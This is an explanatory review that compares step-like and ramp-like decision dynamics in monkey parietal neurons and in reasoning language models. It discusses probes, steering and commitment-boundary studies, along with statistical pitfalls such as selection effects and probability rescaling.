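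To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt, a method called steering. This often flipped the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. Sometimes the model supported the new answer with a made-up claim, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

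Because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, part of the effect may have come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. In one reasoning model, they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it.

Steering for only a few tokens at a fixed distance from the prompt could show when the direction matters. In *Time-varying perturbations can distinguish among integrate-to-threshold models for perceptual decision-making* (2009), Zhou, Wong-Lin and Holmes simulated similar brief pulses in models of human decisions. Later pulses had less effect on the average decision time because more trials had already reached the threshold. Late steering may likewise have a weak effect because many runs have already produced the output, so a weak effect does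 not by itself show that the remaining runs are committed.

The more accurate an early prediction is, the more strongly it supports commitment. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question in 90% of runs and "no" to another in 90% of runs. A probe that only recognises which question was asked has an AUC of 0.9 from the start (own arithmetic), yet each run still has a 10% chance of producing the less common answer. An AUC of 0.99 or more leaves much less room for chance, so under ordinary sampling most answers to the anachronism questions were probably settled before the reasoning began.

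But even when the answer is settled, the model may not have chosen it yet. It might work out the answer only in its last line and still reach the same one every time. The probe could then succeed by reading a property of the question that the model uses later. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly warns that activations that seem to represent future options may encode facts about the situation, or that the probe may have learned to work out the option from them. Cox and colleagues also think their probes found general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a stored answer.

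The early answers were also easy to overturn. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its correct answers to the anachronism questions. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most of the answers did not need the written reasoning.

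## What do single runs show?

Researchers cannot tell from an average whether the individual runs step or ramp, so they have to look at the runs themselves. This is difficult because noise can hide a step or make a ramp look jagged. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether neurons in one small area of the monkey brain step or ramp, and similar arguments apply to language models.

### Testing for steps and ramps run by run

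The simplest check is to plot individual traces. The researcher should choose the runs at random, because a large enough set of noisy traces will contain some that look like steps and others that look like ramps. If the steps are much larger than the noise, a few dozen traces may be enough to show them.

If the noise is larger, the histogram test described earlier may still help. Steps at different times give two clusters that stay in place, while a ramp shared by every run gives one cluster that rises as the output approaches. But two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so a step of 1.5 standard deviations will never produce two peaks, however many runs there are.

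The variance across runs is another clue. Each process in the table lasts 100 tokens, and any step is equally likely to occur at each token.

| Variance at token (own arithmetic) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ramp in every run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Random walk with steps of size 0.05 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
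| One step of 0.5, up or down with equal chance | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.250 |

When all runs step upwards, the variance rises and then falls, because the runs end at the same level. When half step up and half step down, the variance grows exactly as it does for a random walk. The autocorrelation is also the same, so neither measure can distinguish these steps from a random walk. A histogram can, because halfway through, half of the stepping runs are still at 0, a quarter are at −0.5 and a quarter are at 0.5, while the random walks form a bell curve.

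The researcher can also fit a step model and a ramp model to some of the runs, then compare how well each predicts the rest. Testing on held-out runs prevents a model from scoring better just because it is flexible enough to fit the noise. The two models should differ only in the shape of the change. For example, if the step can come at any token, the ramp should be able to start at any token.

It also helps to simulate runs from each model and check that the comparison identifies the model that generated them. A very short ramp is almost the same as a step, so estimating how many tokens the climb takes may be more useful than choosing between the two.

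### Do neurons in the parietal cortex step?

The neurons in dispute are in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. On average, a neuron that responds to the location of one target fires faster and faster before the monkey chooses that target, and more slowly before it chooses the other. Many researchers took these ramps as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence.

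In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted two models to 40 such neurons. In the ramp model, the firing rate follows a random walk, with a drift that depends on the motion, until it reaches an upper limit. In the step model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower one. In both models, spikes occur at random, and more often when the rate is higher.

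The step model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The researchers compared the models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility, without holding back data for testing. By their usual standard, the evidence was strong for steps in 25 neurons and for ramps in 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rates well, accounting for 94% (steps) and 78% (ramps) of their variation. They differed more clearly in how well they predicted the variance across trials. The step model accounted for 40% of the variation in this measure, while the ramp model predicted it worse than a constant would have.

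When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials to the estimated steps, the average stayed flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. They acknowledge that such plots do not rule out ramps. They also point out that neurons could step at different times within one trial, in which case their combined activity would still ramp.

In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* (2016), Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues objected that steps could not explain the results of other experiments. In one, monkeys could respond as soon as they were ready. If the neurons all stepped at the end of the decision, their firing should have stayed at a neutral level until then in slow trials, but it did not. Steps at scattered times could explain this result. But in another experiment, monkeys saw a series of shapes that each provided some evidence, and the neurons' firing changed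 in a graded way after each shape. If a neuron could step only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because the neuron would more often have stepped already. Shadlen and colleagues found no such decline.

They also argued that the comparison was unfair because the step could come at any time, but the ramp had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, while each trial showed 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the monkey began accumulating evidence at different times in different trials, only the step model could account for that variation. The reply, *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), called the objections interesting but not relevant to the finding that steps described most of the neurons better.

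### A missing baseline that favoured steps

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, also pointed out that a downward-drifting rate in the ramp model could keep falling until the neuron was almost silent. Real neurons settled at about 10 spikes per second when the motion strongly favoured the other target. Every late spike on those trials therefore counted against the ramp model, whereas the step model's lower level could be 10.

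In simulations of neurons whose rates followed the ramp model, the original comparison correctly favoured ramps in all but one data set. When 10 spikes per second were added to every rate and nothing else was changed, the same comparison strongly favoured steps. This error did not appear in the original simulations because their neurons never produced the late spikes that caused it.

The recorded neurons fitted this explanation. Nine of the 40 had an estimated lower level below 2 spikes per second, and the ramp model did better for five of those nine but only four of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also removed spikes at random from 16 neurons recorded in the experiment where monkeys could respond at any time. This doubled the number for which the ramp model did better, from four to eight.

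In *No cause for pause*, Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017) then tested a ramp model with a baseline. They report that the ramp and step models were now each better for about half of the neurons. But many of the neurons that switched to the ramp model did not have clearly ramping averages to begin with, and the step model still did better when they used only the early part of each trial. They also found that a test based on the covariance of the responses could not reliably tell the models apart. The last two rows of the variance table show how this can happen.

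Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, made both models more realistic. When they allowed for less random spiking patterns, the step model still described more neurons. When they also made the ramp model more flexible, the two models described about the same number. For many neurons, however, the ramp model's fitted random walk was very noisy. Such a walk can reach its limit in a few large moves, so it may look much like a step in a single trial. Whether a neuron was labeled as stepping or ramping now depended on details of the models that matter little for the decision itself.

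### Many neurons in one decision

Single trials are hard to interpret partly because one neuron produces too few spikes to show how its rate changes within a trial. Recording many similar neurons together would help, but according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, this was hard to do because LIP neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are not grouped together. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the older approach of recording one neuron at a time to studying how a flock turns by watching one bird over and over.

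In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used a newer type of probe to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once. Two monkeys judged moving dots in eight sessions and could respond whenever they were ready. The researchers combined the neurons' activity into one trace per trial in three ways. They weighted the neurons to make the trace as close as possible to a straight ramp, they used the pattern that explained the most variation, and they averaged the neurons that responded to one of the targets.

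The other two methods gave traces similar to the first method's without fitting a ramp, which suggests that the first method's ramp fit did not create the pattern. In single trials, the traces wandered up and down and spread apart. In 5,927 trials with weak or no overall motion, the variance across trials grew with time, and the autocorrelation was close to that of a random walk. The theoretical curve had one adjustable value, which allowed for variation from other sources.

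Random spiking can also make a trace wander, but it would not produce fluctuations that last from one 51-millisecond window to the next. A single shared step is harder to rule out from these statistics, because steps up or down at random times can have the same variance and autocorrelation as a random walk. The wandering traces are more direct evidence against a shared step, and a histogram at a fixed time would also be useful. *eLife* assessed the paper's evidence for this kind of noisy accumulation as convincing.

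The result is also compatible with steps in individual neurons. If many neurons stepped at different moments, their sum could wander or climb in small increments. Similarly, individual features in a language model might switch on suddenly while a projection that combines them rises smoothly. A researcher who can record every activation can check both the features and the projection, but should state which one a claim is about.

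LIP researchers are also asking how general this one-dimensional signal is. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to make one eye movement to report that they had finished deciding and a later one to report what they had decided. In the standard task, monkeys report both with a single movement, which makes it hard to separate the decision from preparation for the movement.

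### A language model's answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for steps in single runs of three reasoning models. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in each answer. They then rescaled the confidence so that 0 was its value without reasoning and 1 was its value after the full reasoning.

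In gpt-oss-20b's runs on mathematics problems, most of these values were close to 0 or 1. Across 3,119 runs, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). Scalena and colleagues call the place where this largest rise occurs the commitment boundary. On average, it was closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end, coming after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the question set.

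The ratio of 4.6 is much larger than ordinary noise would give. Among 50 independent changes drawn from a bell curve, the largest is about 1.2 times the second largest. Even a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, gives a median ratio of about 2 (own arithmetic). The runs therefore contain unusually large single changes in confidence.

But the ratio does not measure how much of the climb happens at once. A run with one rise of 0.46 and five of 0.10 also has a ratio of 4.6, although more than half of its climb comes from the smaller rises. The largest rise as a share of the total climb would measure this more directly.

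The researchers also left out runs in which the model was already right without reasoning, and runs in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The result therefore applies to runs in which reasoning made a large difference. This selection makes sense for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but many of the excluded runs probably had only small changes of similar size, which would have lowered the median ratio had they been included. The 3,119 runs probably all come from the 8,000 sampled on the mathematics problems, in which case they make up 39% of that set.

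It is also unclear how confidence was measured. The main text defines it as the model's highest probability for any answer, but an appendix describes it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. Under the first definition, the largest rise in confidence could be for an answer other than the one the model finally gives.

### How probabilities can turn a climb into a step

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so they change slowly near either end and quickly in the middle. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limits. They are also closer to what a language model computes, since between two possible tokens they are simply the difference between the model's scores. Suppose the log-odds of an answer climb fairly evenly over five sentences:

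| Sentences completed (own arithmetic) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −8 | −5 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

A rise in log-odds spread over five sentences looks like a jump at one sentence when converted to probabilities. The largest change in log-odds is 4 and the others are each 3, a ratio of 1.3. In probabilities, the largest change is 0.76 and the next largest is 0.11, a ratio of 6.8.

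A slower climb would not have this effect. If the log-odds rose from −8 to 8 in 50 equal steps, the two largest changes in probability would both be 0.08. The values would still form two clusters, because the probability would be below 0.1 or above 0.9 after about three quarters of the sentences (own arithmetic). The two clusters are therefore weak evidence for a step. The high ratio is better evidence that the answer changes within a few sentences, but it doesn't show that one sentence accounts for the whole change. Repeating both analyses with log-odds would help if the researcher limits the influence of extremely small probabilities, whose log-odds can change greatly for trivial reasons.

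A jump could also occur because the answer has just appeared in the text for the first time. If a sentence works out that x = 49, a model forced to answer straight afterwards can copy 49 from the text. Comparing the boundary where the jump occurs with the first mention of the answer would test this.

### Aligning runs to their largest jump

The commitment boundary is a run's largest rise, so aligning runs to it creates the same kind of selection effect as aligning learners to the start of a good streak. Suppose each run has 50 independent changes, one per sentence, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If we align these runs to their largest rise, the average jumps by 2.25 at that point and falls by about 0.05 at each of the other 49 sentences (own arithmetic). The average looks like a sudden decision, although each run is a random walk.

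A gradual climb can look sudden for the same reason. Suppose confidence rises by 0.02 per sentence on average, with random variation of 0.05. The aligned average then rises by 0.13 at time zero, about seven times its average rise at the other sentences (own arithmetic). This affects the paper's plots of answer probability, which show a sharp rise at the boundary. It also affected the aligned averages for LIP neurons, because the researchers estimated the steps from the same spikes they plotted.

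A better check would find the jump with one measurement and estimate its size with another. For language models, the researcher could find the jump using one wording of the request for an answer, then estimate its size using another. Fluctuations caused by the first wording would mostly disappear in the second measurement, while a change in what the model would answer should remain.

Confidence after the boundary is more informative, because the definition does not require it to stay high. Scalena and colleagues report that in every run it stayed above the halfway point between its value without reasoning and its value with full reasoning. The forced answers after the boundary almost always matched the final answer. This is good evidence that the forced answer usually becomes stable, whether that takes one sentence or several.

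### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

The researchers tested whether the reasoning after the boundary matters by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from a math competition. They shifted each chosen number up or down by at most 5 and then made the model answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole text and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

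| Share of numbers corrupted | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, corrupted before the boundary | 61% | 27% |
| Same answer, corrupted after the boundary | 95% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did much more damage than errors after it, but the conditions also differed in how much intact text the model could use. When the errors came late, the model still had all the correct reasoning up to the boundary, whereas it had no later text in which to notice or correct early errors. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers while keeping the later text intact.

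Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text also had some influence. This could happen if the model repeats its answer near the end and the corrupted numbers include that repetition. The test therefore supports the claim that the text before the boundary is usually enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the later text has no effect.

### Finding the boundary from activations

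Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to classify each sentence's activations as showing no confident guess, a temporary guess or the final answer. A probe signalled the boundary once it had classified two sentences in a row as showing the final answer. The table shows the results on held-out mathematics problems.

| Model | Signalled too early | Detected | Exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
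|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 92% | 27% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 62% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 98% | 4% | 19% |

The text describes the delay as a fraction of the reasoning. It describes detection as a signal at the boundary or within two sentences after it, but this is hard to reconcile with the other figures. For Qwen3-14B, the probe detected 98% of boundaries, yet only 4% of its signals came exactly at the boundary, and the typical delay was 19% of the reasoning. Early signals, detections and misses add up to roughly 100% for each model, so "detected" probably means the probe signalled at any time after the boundary.

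The probes are therefore better at detecting that the forced answer has become stable than at identifying when it became stable. That may be enough to save computation. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first prediction of a final answer kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

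The researchers labelled the training examples using forced answers, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about those labels, but does not independently confirm that the model has made a decision. The probe may also detect the style of text that follows an answer, such as text that checks or restates it.

### Climbs without a push, and steps that reverse

Even a clear ramp in a single run would not show that something was pushing the model towards the output. In the coin-toss example, every run climbed to the threshold without any push. The LIP recordings include similar trials, in which the dots had no overall direction and so favoured neither target, but the monkeys still chose one. Steinemann and colleagues attribute part of the climb in these trials to growing pressure to respond. In their model, noise in the evidence determines which target the monkey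 chooses, apart from any small bias.

Steps can be undone. The models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* often gave temporary answers before the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's runs on mathematics problems, these answers had an average probability of 0.69. Runs with temporary answers were also longer, at about 688 tokens versus 306 for runs without them. Someone watching one of these runs might have mistaken the first temporary answer for a commitment. Similarly, when Latimer and colleagues estimated steps for one example neuron, the direction of the step did not always match the monkey's choice.

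A smooth change in the model's scores for the possible answers can also produce a step in its answer. With greedy decoding, the forced answer switches as soon as one answer's score overtakes another's, even if both have been changing slowly. If noise caused the change in scores, it also determined when the step occurred.

Asking the model for an answer may itself produce some of the apparent commitment. Scalena and colleagues note that the request pushes the model to settle on an answer when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.
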